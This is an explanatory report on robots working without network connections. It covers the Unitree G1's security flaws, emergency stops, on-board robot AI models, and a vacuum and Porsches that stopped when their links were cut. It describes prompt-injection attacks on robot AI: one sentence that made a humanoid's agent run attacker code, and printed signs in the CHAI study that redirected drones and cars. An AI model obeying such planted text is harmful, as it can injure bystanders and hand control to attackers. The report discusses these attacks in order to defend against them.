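| Status reports to Unitree | Any remote diagnosis based on them | Everything the robot does itself |
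| Update service | New features and security fixes | The software already installed |
| Conversation server | Spoken answers | Walking, the app, the handheld controller |
| Wi-Fi | All of the above, and most of the phone app | Walking, the handheld controller |
| Bluetooth | First set-up, and moving to a new Wi-Fi network | Everything else, once the robot is on Wi-Fi |
| Controller's radio | Manual control, and any stop button on the controller | Walking, with commands from the app or on-board software |

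The evidence that the G1 can work without a connection is strongest for walking and balance. Mayoral-Vilches found that the main motion program and the program that estimates the robot's posture ran on the robot's own computer, together using the equivalent of nearly two processor cores. A robot that sent its balance calculations to a distant server would also fall over whenever the network was slow. Someone with a G1 could test this by switching off the router while the robot walks.

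The phone app is less certain to work without internet access. The robot runs its own server for setting up the app's video and control link, so a local network might be enough. But Laflamme found that the app gets the robot's key through Unitree's cloud, so the phone may need an internet connection at least once, even if the robot never has one.

The G1's speech recognition seems to run on the robot, while its chat program keeps a connection to an outside server. A disconnected G1 might therefore recognize a question but be unable to answer it, unless the owner ran a suitable AI model on board.

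An attacker can also get in through a working voice assistant. *Skynet Starter Kit* (Qu), a talk by Darknavy researchers, describes how one spoken or written sentence was enough to trick a humanoid's on-board AI agent into running the researchers' code with full privileges. Anyone close enough to talk to the robot could try this, so removing every radio would not prevent the attack if the microphones stayed on and the assistant worked offline.

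Closing the update channel also blocks the fixes for the Bluetooth flaws. The owner could install updates by hand if Unitree supplied the files, but the robot's checks on those files are weak. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a record in the US government's vulnerability database, an outsider could alter an update and a Unitree robot would still accept it as genuine. As of February 2026, the problem appeared to affect Unitree's whole range, although nobody had publicly shown how to install a harmful update without the owner's knowledge. An owner who installs updates from a memory stick should therefore get the files directly from Unitree.

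### Why blocking the internet is not isolation

Blocking the robot's internet access at the router is easy and worth doing. It should stop the status reports, and it closes the worst attack route Darknavy found. That route combined the attack on the AI agent with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, which let an attacker control any Unitree robot connected to the internet.

But a router controls only the traffic that passes through it, which excludes Bluetooth and the signal from the G1's handheld controller. The controller uses a separate radio standard called LoRa in the 2.4 GHz band. According to heise online's *39C3*, the Darknavy team found that this link had no encryption and only very weak checks on who was sending, and used it to take control of other people's robots. Devices on the local network can also reach the robot without the internet. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes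 a flaw that lets such a device take over a G1 EDU without a password.

An attacker may also be able to bypass the owner's router and all its rules by connecting the robot to another network. Laflamme used the second Bluetooth flaw to make a G1 join a Wi-Fi hotspot that he controlled. A mobile modem would also let the robot's traffic bypass the router. The photographs of the G1's circuit boards show a Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module but no obvious modem. However, one start-up script that Mayoral-Vilches lists has a name that refers to SIM cards and mobile-network settings, so buyers should check whether their version has a modem.

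Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that owners should connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and disable Bluetooth. He added that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which most owners can't do and which might affect their warranty. A cruder option is to remove the wireless module, which would disable both Wi-Fi and Bluetooth while leaving the controller's radio in place.

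### Carrying a connection into an isolated building

A robot can also bring its radios into a building that has no outside connection. Suppose a laboratory keeps ten G1s on a network with no internet access and sends one to a trade fair, where someone infects it over Bluetooth. Back in the laboratory, it could infect the other nine, record conversations and map the rooms. It could store the recordings and send them the next time it left the building. If the attacker waited in the car park with a strong enough antenna, or the robot had a mobile modem, it could also send and receive data while inside the laboratory.

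Researchers have tested parts of this scenario. In the GEEKCon demonstration, one robot infected another that was offline. Mayoral-Vilches installed an AI hacking program on a G1, and the program used the robot's computer to map Unitree's servers and plan attacks on them. The servers rejected the program's anonymous login, and he chose not to use the credentials it found on the robot. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that a G1 could move from system to system inside an air-gapped site, but they describe no test at such a site. Alias Robotics, which develops the hacking program, argues that only similar AI can defend against it. The experiment doesn't support that argument, since checking robots before they enter a site might work just as well.

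When a robot returns from outside the site, the laboratory could keep it away from the other robots until staff have reinstalled its software from a trusted copy. It would be simpler to use separate robots inside and outside the site. British police should perhaps consider these precautions too. Makris was worried because Nottinghamshire Police had begun testing a Go2, which had the first Bluetooth flaw, and he said the force ignored his attempts to warn it.

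### The wireless emergency stop

A wireless emergency stop usually depends on a heartbeat signal, which the handheld unit sends several times a second. Pressing the button interrupts the signal, and a receiver on the machine then cuts or reduces motor power. A flat battery, a broken antenna or walking out of range has the same effect.

Industrial safety rules generally require a machine under wireless control to stop when it loses the control signal, though the details depend on the type of machine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which repeals the 2006 machinery directive, has separate headings for emergency stops and for the failure of a communication network connection. Stopping when the signal is lost makes sense for a crane or a robot arm, which is usually safest when it isn't moving.

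The studies of the G1 don't cover what the robot does when it loses its controller's signal. If it needs the signal to move, removing every radio will immobilize it, though a software change could let it walk again. If it doesn't need the signal, it will keep walking. In both cases, a G1 that walks without radios can't be stopped remotely, and changing its software won't fix that.

A stop that doesn't use radio avoids this choice.

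| Type of stop | How far away it works | With every radio removed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button on a wireless handheld unit | Across a room or further | Lost | Interference can stop the robot or block a stop command, depending on the design |
| Button on a cable | The length of the cable | Still works | The cable can snag and limits where the robot walks |
| Button on the robot's body | Arm's length | Still works | Someone has to get close |

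Getting close can take a while. Suppose a robot walks away at 1 metre per second, and a person 5 metres behind follows at a brisk 1.5 metres per second (invented figures). The person catches up after:

5 ÷ (1.5 − 1) = 10 seconds

By then the robot has gone another 10 metres. A person who runs gets there sooner, but has to reach for a button on a moving machine weighing about 40 kg. In a fenced area, a second button that cuts power to the robot's charging station wouldn't help, because the robot runs on its battery. A cable is better for early tests, and a support frame like the one in the study's photographs keeps the robot from falling when its power goes off.

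The stop should also bypass the robot's main computer. When Qu took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter from Yicai Global, the robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. If a stop button only sends a request to the main computer, an intruder who controls that computer can ignore it, whether it arrives by radio or wire. A button wired to cut the motors' power directly would still work.

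A humanoid falls over when its motors lose power, so a better design gives the robot a second or two to crouch before a separate timer cuts the power. The main computer can't override this timer. If the computer is working properly, it uses the delay to sit the robot down. The timer still stops the robot if an intruder controls the computer, though the robot may fall.

An owner who needs to stop the robot from a distance could keep one radio only for that. Its receiver would connect only to the power switch, so it couldn't carry commands to the robot's software or send data out of the building. Someone with a jammer could still halt the robot, but they couldn't use this radio to steer it, listen through it or infect it.

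## Robots whose AI model runs on board

Unitree's G1 balances using software on its own computer, but its chat program needs an outside server. Robots that handle objects may also depend on outside computers, because they need a large AI model to follow an instruction such as "fold the shirt", and developers often run at least part of that model in a data centre. In June 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that controls a robot's arms without a network connection. It performs almost as well as Google's networked model on short, familiar tasks. For longer jobs, the robot still needs a planner, which Google offers as an online service.

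### From camera images to movements

On-Device is a vision-language-action model, which takes in pictures and words and puts out movements. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, give the details of a widely used model of this kind, π0, on a robot with two arms and three cameras:

1. A vision encoder turns each picture into 256 tokens, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process.
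2. A language model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) combines these tokens with the words of the instruction.
3. A much smaller "action expert" drafts a sequence of 50 movement commands and refines it in ten rounds. Each command contains 14 numbers, which together set the position of both arms and grippers.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the commands, takes new pictures and starts again.

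Producing commands in batches covers short delays. At 50 commands a second, a batch of 50 lasts one second, so a robot with a remote model could keep working through an interruption shorter than that. A longer batch would cover a longer interruption, but the robot would be acting on old pictures and might knock over a glass that someone had just put down.

Google's networked model, released three months before On-Device, runs a large part in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the cloud part responds in under 160 milliseconds, and the robot takes about 250 milliseconds in total to go from camera image to movement. If the link fails, the decoder receives nothing new, so the arms presumably stop after the last batch of movements.

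Google put the large part in the cloud because such models are slow and need special hardware. In its tests, the networked model outperformed smaller models running on a workstation and followed some instructions in languages that the smaller models could not handle. All the models had been trained on the same mix of data, and Google suspects that the networked model did better because it combined a larger underlying model with such diverse data. A model of the same size would presumably perform as well on the robot, if the robot could carry a computer powerful enough to run it.

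For longer jobs, Google adds a separate planner. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives the example of packing a suitcase for London. The planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, selects which clothes to take, and sends the action model an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The action model turns the instruction into movements lasting a few seconds each, and the planner checks whether the step worked before sending the next instruction.

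The planner can be slow because the robot needs it only between steps, much as a robotaxi needs its remote assistant only at difficult junctions. The action model has to respond many times a second, so it gains more from being on board. A planner moved on board would still need the network to look up some information, such as tomorrow's weather in London.

### Delay, computing power, heat and battery life

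Jiang and colleagues work at NVIDIA, which makes chips for both robots and data centres. They calculated how fast π0 could run in different places and treated ten decisions a second as acceptable.

| Where the model runs | Delay | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot (NVIDIA's Jetson Thor computer) | 53 ms | 19 |
| Data-centre chip nearby, over Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms | 120 |
| Data-centre chip nearby, over 5G | 28 ms | 36 |
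| Data-centre chip nearby, over 4G | 73 ms | 14 |
| Distant data centre, over 4G | 273 ms | 3.7 |

On these figures, the on-board computer is fast enough for π0 and is faster than a remote one when the network is poor, but the figures are theoretical best cases. When the researchers checked their method on a desktop chip, real software reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. Software can fall much further short. In *GigaBrain-0* (2025), π0 took 1.28 seconds per decision on the Jetson Orin, Thor's predecessor. That is 24 times the delay predicted for Thor, which has only about 7.5 times Orin's computing power, so much of the difference probably comes from the software.

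Memory is often what slows an on-board computer down. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) compares Thor with a desktop graphics card that does arithmetic at a similar speed but reads its memory more than six times as fast. The estimated minimum delay is 340 milliseconds on Thor and 108 on the desktop card, because Thor spends much of its time waiting for data to arrive from memory. Thor's maximum power is far lower, however, at 130 watts against 575. At full power, one decision would use:

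130 × 0.340 ≈ 44 joules on Thor

575 × 0.108 ≈ 62 joules on the desktop card

A remote computer's main advantage is that it can run a bigger model. Jiang and colleagues estimate that Thor could make only about two decisions a second with a 17-billion-parameter model, while a data-centre chip could make nearly ten with an 81-billion-parameter model. If π0 also processed 1,000 earlier moments, the data-centre chip could make almost 12 decisions a second and Thor 1.3. An on-board model may therefore be unable to use observations from a few minutes earlier.

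The computer also drains the battery. Thor draws between 40 and 130 watts, according to *From Traditional Automation to Embodied Wireless Intelligence* (2026). Suppose a robot has a 900 watt-hour battery and uses 300 watts for everything else (invented figures). It would run for 3 hours without the AI computer, but with the computer at full power it would run for:

900 ÷ (300 + 130) ≈ 2.1 hours

At 40 watts it would last a little over 2.6 hours. This limit matters for a humanoid walking around a warehouse but hardly at all for a pair of arms plugged into the wall.

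Nearly all of that power becomes heat. In tests for *LoopQ* (2026), Thor stayed at or below 56 °C and never slowed down, but its fan was running at maximum speed. A robot with a sealed casing in a hot kitchen might have more trouble staying cool. Developers often compress models by storing each parameter less precisely, which saves memory. But on Thor, none of the compressed versions tested ran faster than the original, and compression never reduced the energy the robot used over a whole run.

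Planning takes much longer, because a planner writes out its reasoning before it answers. *LocalNav* (2026), an independent comparison of local and remote operation, timed 475 queries to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro over the network and found an average reply time of 10.86 seconds. A Jetson Orin of the kind the researchers mounted on a Unitree robot dog could generate roughly 400 tokens (pieces of words) in about 10 seconds, but they aimed for 200 because the same chip also had to handle mapping and steering. An on-board planner can therefore match a remote one's speed if it reasons briefly, although a smaller model that reasons briefly may well plan worse.

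Some researchers combine local and remote models. In the real-robot tests of *VLA-ULAP* (2026), a very small on-board predictor was set to make three-quarters of the decisions, while a cloud model made the first decision and some later ones. This reduces network use, but a robot designed this way still can't start a task without a connection.

### On-Device against the networked version

*Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) gives success rates for On-Device, for Google's networked model and for the best earlier on-board model. Some figures are approximate because they come from charts.

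| Test | Networked | On-Device | Earlier on-board model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks with changes to the scene, the instruction or the movement needed | 60–75% | 52–74% | 11–36% |
| Seven tasks learned from fewer than 100 examples, such as zipping a lunch box, drawing a card and pouring salad dressing | 80% | 68% | 53% |

Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) claims that On-Device "performed similarly" to the networked model in generalizing and following instructions. That seems fair for the nine tasks, but on the seven newly learned tasks, On-Device failed 32% of the time and the networked model 20%, which is a noticeable difference.

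Neither document gives the number of trials. Google ran 20 trials per task in most of its March 2025 tests of long tasks. If it did the same here, each model had 140 trials across the seven tasks, and the 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. With 10 trials per task, the margin would be about 14 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

Later in 2025, an improved networked model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, outperformed On-Device on all three kinds of robot that Google tested. Google warned that the comparison wasn't equal because On-Device had been trained on less data.

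In July 2026 Google released a second on-board model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) compares it with the first version on two robots that were new to both. After training, the new model succeeded 53.3% of the time on the SO101, compared with 6.7% for the old one. On the Dexmate, the figures were 75.6% and 33.3%. Google again leaves out the number of trials, but the percentages are possible with as few as 15 trials on the SO101 and 45 on the Dexmate. Even with so few trials, differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

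Google hasn't published a comparison between On-Device 2 and its current networked model, so outsiders can't tell exactly how the gap in performance has changed. It was already small in 2025 on short tabletop tasks like those in the training data. On-board models have since become much better at learning to control new robots. The gap has probably widened for unfamiliar tasks and complicated bodies, which Google lists as weaknesses of On-Device 2. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says the networked Gemini Robotics 2 can make a humanoid walk, crouch and tie knots with five-fingered hands.

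Google offers both on-board models only to selected testers, but other robot owners have alternatives. The *GigaBrain-0* paper reports that the model's small version, with an eighth of π0's parameters, had a success rate comparable to π0's 80%. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) measures how fast 18 openly available models run on two on-board computers.

An owner who disconnects On-Device may also lose some protection. Google recommends pairing it with a reasoning model that recognizes dangerous instructions, and with simpler controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. The controllers can run on the robot. Google's 2025 set-up checked instructions through an online service, so a disconnected robot would need a local replacement for that service.

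### A robot that loses its connection while clearing a table

Suppose a two-armed robot is clearing a dining table, with a tray for dishes and a bin within reach. Its action model runs on board and its planner runs remotely. Halfway through, the planner sends an instruction to put a plate in the tray, and the connection drops while the robot is holding the plate. Cutting power to the arms would drop the plate, so the fallback state has to include putting it down. The planner can no longer send instructions for the five other items still on the table.

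| Item | What the robot knows | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Plate in its gripper | It already has the instruction and can see the tray | Finish |
| Two empty cups | They go in the same tray as the cups it has already cleared | Clear them, if they are on a saved plan |
| Half-full glass | Somebody may still be drinking from it | Leave it |
| Folded sheet of paper | It could be rubbish or a letter | Leave it |
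| Steak knife beside a guest's hand | A mistake could injure someone | Leave it and keep the arms away |

The on-board model can go on to clear the cups if the planner sent the whole list at the start, but if the planner sends one step at a time, the robot has to stop after the plate. The planner could also mark which items to leave if the connection fails, much as a ship's designers define its fallback states before it sails.

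For items that can't hurt anyone, the robot can compare the cost of a mistake with the cost of leaving the item. Suppose it takes a person 10 seconds to clear one item, and the robot has a 5% chance of being wrong about each (invented figures). Putting a cup in the wrong place costs 30 seconds, but throwing away an important letter costs an hour, or 3,600 seconds. The expected costs of acting are:

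0.05 × 30 = 1.5 seconds for the cup

0.05 × 3,600 = 180 seconds for the paper

The robot should therefore clear the cup and leave the paper, even though it is equally sure about both. This calculation doesn't work for the knife, because saving 10 seconds isn't worth any real chance of an injury. The robot needs a fixed rule to protect people, such as stopping whenever someone comes within reach. Google's newest planner can trigger such a stop, but a robot that relies on a remote planner for this loses the protection when the connection drops, so a simple sensor on the robot would be safer.

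The robot also has to notice when a step has failed. At On-Device's 68% success rate on newly learned tasks, the chance of clearing three items (the plate and both cups) without a failure is:

0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 31%

If the robot notices each failure and can try once more, its chance of clearing each item rises to about 90%, and of clearing all three to about 72%. This assumes that a failed attempt does no damage and that the second attempt doesn't fail for the same reason. Neither assumption holds if the first attempt sends a cup rolling onto the floor.

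Some failures are easy to detect without a large model. If the gripper's fingers close completely, for example, the robot isn't holding anything. Judging how far a whole task has progressed is harder. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that even Google's new planner judged progress correctly in only 57.4% of tests, although it scored 91.3% at finding the moment a particular event happened. A disconnected robot should therefore rely on simple checks of each item and leave a person to decide whether the table is clear.

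When the robot has done what it can, it should fold its arms and say aloud what it has left undone. If the connection returns, it should send new pictures before accepting another step, since somebody may have finished the glass or picked up the letter.

### Instructions that arrive through the camera

A robot that runs everything on board still takes in outside information through its cameras, which may include written text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether printed signs could redirect drones and vehicles that use vision-language models, which interpret pictures and answer in words. They assume the attacker can't touch the machine or break into its software, but knows its task and standing instructions and can practise on the same model beforehand.

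The researchers tested four systems. A drone had to choose a roof for an emergency landing. DriveLM, a driving system, had to decide what a car should do in photographs of real streets. CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, had to find a particular police car. The fourth was a small robot car in a corridor, with another vehicle blocking its way. The researchers added the signs digitally to images for the first three tests and printed them on paper for the robot car.

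The researchers used two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL 2.5. The table shows how often each gave the answer the attacker wanted, first with no sign and then with one. The results for the first three systems come from images that they hadn't used to design the signs.

| Test | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% → 71% | 22% → 52% |
| DriveLM | 2% → 82% | 33% → 51% |
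| CloudTrack | 0% → 91% | 15% → 67% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4% → 88% | 17% → 54% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | 4% → 93% | 17% → 42% |

The signs misled InternVL less often, but it was also wrong more often without them. GPT-4o was probably misled more often because it reads text better, as Burbano and colleagues suggest. In one robot-car test, it identified a risk of collision from driving forward but still told the car to proceed because of the sign. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on DriveLM, so bystanders might not understand the instructions on a sign.

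The robot-car percentages are based on the model's decisions about photographs taken from different positions and in different light, not on crashes. The researchers also flew the drone in a simulator where its decisions controlled the flight. It always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but went to the dangerous roof in 92% of runs when there was one.

These results don't show that a sign could redirect a commercial robotaxi or a robot running On-Device. Both models tested are general-purpose models from 2024, and the attack targets systems that put their decisions into words before acting. On-Device turns pictures directly into movements, so it might react differently. But a planner does work in words, so moving it on board to keep the robot working without a connection doesn't remove this weakness.

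Removing a robot's radios doesn't stop an attacker's sign from reaching the AI model, because the sign comes in through a camera that the robot needs for its work. Burbano and colleagues ran InternVL on a local computer, and the signs still worked. The camera remains open to outside signals, as a ship's satellite-positioning receiver does. Isolation does force the attacker to put something in the camera's view, and it stops the robot from sending data out by radio. But one poster could affect every robot that passes, and an isolated robot would have to wait longer for a software fix and couldn't be stopped remotely.

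Burbano and colleagues suggest three defences but test none. A filter could look for written instructions in the picture, or for evidence of interference in the model's answer. Developers could train models to resist malicious signs. Researchers could try to adapt existing mathematical guarantees against attacks that use printed patterns. The team doubts that ignoring text would work on public roads, where a car has to obey a road worker's sign without knowing who the worker is. A machine therefore has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in its situation.

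A home robot has an easier problem, because it can accept orders only from members of the household and treat writing on objects as a label. For vehicles, a separate brake that uses a distance sensor and works independently of the language model would have stopped the robot car from hitting the vehicle in front, whatever was written on the sign. But it wouldn't have kept the drone from choosing the wrong roof, because nothing was blocking the way there.

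## A robot vacuum and a group of cars that stopped when cut off

A machine that has everything it needs on board can still stop when it loses its connection, if its software requires regular contact with someone outside. This seems to have happened to an iLife A11 robot vacuum owned by the engineer Harishankar Narayanan, and to hundreds of Porsches in Russia in late 2025. The Porsches were driven by people rather than AI, but they are relevant because they could physically run without a connection and may have stopped when they lost it. There is fairly good evidence that the machines stopped, but nobody has proved why.

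### What happened to the vacuum

Narayanan noticed that his new vacuum kept sending logs and telemetry to its manufacturer, so he blocked the addresses that received them but left the update servers reachable. The vacuum worked for a few days and then wouldn't turn on, according to Hackaday's *Robot Phone Home Or Else* (2025). The service centre found nothing wrong and sent it back, and a few days later it failed again. This happened several times until the warranty ran out, and then he took the vacuum apart.

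According to Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum*, the engineer found a debugging port that gave full access to the vacuum's computer without a password. The logs contained a command with a timestamp that matched the moment the vacuum stopped. He reversed the command and restarted the vacuum, and it worked. He also found a program called rtty that allows full remote control, according to Polskie Radio's *Chinese robot vacuum bricked after blocking data, engineer says in privacy row*.

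| What Narayanan reports observing | What he or others inferred | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The vacuum failed repeatedly at home but worked at the service centre | Blocking the telemetry caused the failures | Some other difference, such as the Wi-Fi or the charging dock |
| The log held a disabling command from the moment of failure | iLife sent the command | A program on the vacuum issued it after too many failed reports |
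| The vacuum worked after he reversed the command and restarted it | The command had disabled it | The restart alone cleared a fault |
| The software included a remote-control program | iLife could use it to shut the vacuum down | iLife installed it for repairs and never used it on this vacuum |

The repeated failures are decent evidence that the block mattered. The evidence that iLife disabled the vacuum in retaliation is much weaker. A reader in a social-media thread started by corbet objected that the accusation depends on how Narayanan interpreted one line in a log. Tom's Hardware presents the retaliation as fact, but Narayanan left open whether it was "intentional punishment or automated enforcement". iLife doesn't seem to have replied publicly, and a Tom's Hardware reader complained that the outlet should have asked it to. The same reader suggested that a manufacturer might want telemetry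 to spot robots that are becoming unsafe. That could explain the data collection, but not why the service centre knew nothing about the lock. iLife's product page disclosed the laser mapping, according to 80 Level's *Programmer Discovers His Smart Vacuum Was Spying on Him*, but iLife didn't disclose that it could disable the vacuum.

Narayanan had blocked only some of the vacuum's connections. If iLife sent the command, it came through one he had left open, and blocking them all would have protected the vacuum. If a program on the vacuum issued the command, blocking them all would also have triggered it. An owner could find out which by resetting the vacuum, blocking every connection and waiting a few weeks.

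### What the vacuum can do offline

Narayanan eventually ran the vacuum without the manufacturer's servers. He has since written replacement software for it, which he publishes under the username codetiger. His hardware notes in *VacuumRobot* describe a main processor and a separate motor controller, both on board. The table is based on the functions listed in *VacuumTiger*, the new software's page.

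| Function | Status in the replacement software |
|---|---|
| Driving and steering | Supported |
| Suction, main brush and side brush | Supported |
| Laser rangefinder | Supported |
| Mapping the home and finding its position | Marked "complete" in one place and "planned" in another |
| Returning to the charging dock | Not listed |
| Scheduled cleaning | Not listed |

A function missing from the list may still work, but a buyer shouldn't count on it. An "offline" vacuum can still use a radio. The new software can send sensor readings over the home network to a mapping program on another computer, so an owner who removed the Wi-Fi module might lose the map. The main processor sends the motor controller a heartbeat signal every 20 milliseconds, which no network failure can interrupt because both chips are inside the vacuum.

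The A11 can probably process its own data, although Tom's Hardware argues that its chip is far too weak and that it has to send the data away. The vacuum ran for days at a time with the telemetry addresses blocked, and it would have failed on its first outing if it had needed the servers at those addresses to navigate. Narayanan also found that it used Google Cartographer, a mapping program. Valetudo's *Supported Robots*, a list from a project that replaces vacuums' cloud services with local control, includes Xiaomi models with the same hardware. The A11's need for contact with iLife therefore looks like a design choice.

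### The Porsches in Russia

In late November 2025, Porsche drivers in Moscow, Krasnodar and other Russian cities began reporting that their engines suddenly shut down or got no fuel, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025). Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, received a surge of repair requests on 28 November. It blamed the Vehicle Tracking System (VTS), a factory-fitted anti-theft module that had lost its satellite link. The figure of "hundreds" seems to come from the Telegram channel Shot, which UNITED24 Media's *Porsche Cars in Russia Turn Into Bricks After Massive Satellite Security Outage* credits with first drawing attention to the outage.

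The module tracks the car's location through satellite positioning and the mobile network, and checks for towing, tampering and jamming, according to the security company Bitdefender. When the connection fails, the system treats this as theft, locks the engine and cuts off the fuel, as Thubron explains in *Hundreds of Porsches across Russia stopped working after unexplained satellite outage*.

Thubron reports that the problem affected any Porsche built after 2013 with the module, but only in Russia. Rolf's service director spoke of combustion-engined cars and saw no pattern by model or engine type, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Porsche Russia Alarm Issues Spark Widespread Vehicle Immobilization* (2025). By January 2026 the estimate had narrowed to cars built from 2013 to 2019, mainly Macans and Cayennes from 2016 to 2018, according to iDNES.cz's *Náhle přestanou jezdit. Porsche a BMW v Rusku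 mají problém*. This range may be more accurate because workshops had seen more cars by then, but those two models may simply be the most common Porsches on Russian roads.

People have proposed three main causes. A Rolf representative said somebody might have done it deliberately, but offered no evidence. Carscoops suggested a faulty software update, and others speculated that Russian cars had missed an update because of the war in Ukraine. The third is that Russian jammers, meant to stop Ukrainian drones, also interfere with the module. Prokopec, in *Už se ví, proč Rusům náhle ve velkém přestávají fungovat jejich Porsche*, treats this as settled, but his source is another Telegram channel, Mash, and he admits that nobody has said which signal the jammers disrupt.

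Jamming still seems the most likely of the three explanations. It would explain why only cars in Russia stopped, and why the problem was becoming more common in January rather than ending with a server repair. iDNES.cz also reports similar failures in BMWs, which a fault at Porsche couldn't explain, though Prokopec found no confirmation of a wider problem.

Porsche has done little to clarify what caused the stoppages. Briefly's *Porsche panic in Russia as cars mysteriously bricked* quotes a spokesperson who called cybersecurity "a central concern" and listed general protections such as secure updates. Particle.news' *Porsche Cars Across Russia Disabled by Vehicle Tracking System Outage*, a summary that needs confirmation, reports that preliminary checks by Porsche's Russian unit suggested the cause was not a design defect. Even if jamming caused the stoppages, Porsche decided how its cars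 respond when the tracker's signal is disrupted.

### What the workarounds suggest

Owners and workshops found several ways to get the cars moving, and these give some clues about the cause.

| Workaround | Reported price | What its success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the module, or disconnecting the battery for up to 10 hours | None given | The module had stored an alarm that a loss of power can clear |
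| Putting a metal shield around the control unit | 8,000 roubles | A false signal, rather than silence, triggers the lock |
| Disabling the anti-theft system | 20,000 to 30,000 roubles | The engine can run without the outside link |
| Reprogramming the engine controller to remove the satellite lock | Up to 150,000 roubles | The engine can run without the outside link |

A restarted car may lock again. One Macan driver paid 32,000 roubles for towing and 28,000 for reprogramming, which came with no guarantee that the lock wouldn't return.

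The metal shield is hard to reconcile with the common account that the cars stopped because they lost their signal. The shield should block the genuine signal as well as the false one, so if losing the signal were enough to lock the engine, the shield would make matters worse. Cars would also lock themselves in underground car parks. The mechanics quoted by iDNES.cz said the cars were receiving a distorted or foreign signal, which would better explain why the shield works. The module may also tolerate losing the signal for a while, in which case shielded cars will stop later, and Prokopec says only that the method works "so far".

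### Why designers treat silence as a threat

In a simple permission check, the manufacturer's server sends the machine a message confirming that it may keep running, and the machine stores the time. Later, perhaps once an hour or each time it starts, the machine checks how old the message is and locks if it is older than a set limit. A heartbeat signal works the same way, but with a limit of seconds rather than days.

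Stopping a machine when it loses contact makes sense as an anti-theft measure, because a thief can block a tracker's signal by jamming it or cutting its antenna. A rental company might use the same check to stop a machine when the customer's right to use it expires. But the check can't distinguish theft from an owner removing the modem or a server crashing.

A longer permission lets the fleet keep running through longer server outages, but it also gives a thief more time to use a stolen machine. In a hypothetical fleet, every machine renews its permission hourly, and each permission lasts 24 hours. A thief who cuts the link can use a stolen machine for up to a day, and a six-hour server outage stops none of them, because every machine has at least 23 hours left when the outage begins. If each permission lasts only two hours, the thief has two hours at most, but the same outage stops the whole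 fleet.

Designers can reduce the harm without giving up theft protection by letting the owner unlock the machine with a code that works offline. They can also make the lock prevent the next start instead of cutting the engine. Prokopec reports that the Porsche system cuts the drive whether the car is parked or moving, which would be dangerous on a motorway even with a driver at the wheel. A driverless car should reach its fallback state before any lock takes effect.

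When a robot is cut off from a planner in a data centre, it loses part of the system it needs to do the job, and changing its settings can't replace that part. If a machine stops because it fails a permission check, removing the check gets it working again, since nothing else it needs is missing, although the owner may need the manufacturer's help to change locked software. The robot usually gets stuck at its next step, while a permission may run out days or weeks after the link fails.

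### A test that outlasts the permission

A buyer who wants to know whether a machine can work in isolation should disconnect it for longer than any permission lasts, restart it, and check every function:

1. Use the machine online for a few days, so that it registers and receives any permissions.
2. List everything it does, including charging, scheduled jobs and the emergency stop.
3. Cut every outside channel. If a second machine is available, block only its telemetry, as Narayanan did.
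4. Work both machines normally until after the longest permission has expired, and note the date on which any function fails.
5. Restart them, and check the whole list again.
6. Disconnect the batteries for a day, reconnect them and repeat the check.
7. Restore the links, and see whether a waiting command or update disables anything.

A reader's story in the discussion of Garbi's *The Day My Smart Vacuum Turned Against Me* shows why the test should start with the device online. The reader bought a set of security cameras, connected two of them to the internet during set-up, and then blocked all outgoing traffic. After about 30 days, those two stopped working with the recorder and required an internet connection to authenticate. The reader reports no such failure in the five cameras that had never been online. This is only an anecdote, but a buyer who tested a camera offline straight from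 the box might have missed the problem.

Checking each function separately matters because a machine can partly fail. In corbet's thread, the owner of an Ecovacs vacuum says that without Wi-Fi, pressing the start button makes it either mop or vacuum at random. A test that checked only whether the vacuum started would miss this fault.

The power cut comes late in the test because it may clear a stored lock or reset a timer, as disconnecting the battery seems to have done for some Porsches. Cutting the power first might therefore hide the fault. The step is still worth including because a machine that loses its clock may need the network to get the date, and without the date it can't check whether its permission is valid.

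A one-hour test will almost always miss a permission that lasts for weeks. Suppose the permission lasts 30 days and the machine renews it only when it runs out. If the tester cuts the link at a random moment, the chance that the permission expires within the next hour is:

1 ÷ (30 × 24) = 1/720, or about 0.14%

If a machine renews a 30-day permission every day, at least 29 days always remain, so even a ten-day test without a connection would never catch the fault. If it renews the permission only when it expires, the same test would catch the fault only a third of the time. A machine that checks its permission only when it starts could run for months and then fail after a routine restart.

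The buyer also has to know how long the permissions last, and the manufacturer may not say. A 60-day test can't reveal a licence that expires after a year. The buyer can ask for a written promise that the machine will never need outside contact to keep working. A fleet owner can also disconnect one machine several months before the rest, so that it reaches any time limit first. That wouldn't give warning of a certificate that expires on a fixed date, because every machine would stop on the same day. The owner could check for one by setting the clock forward on a spare machine.

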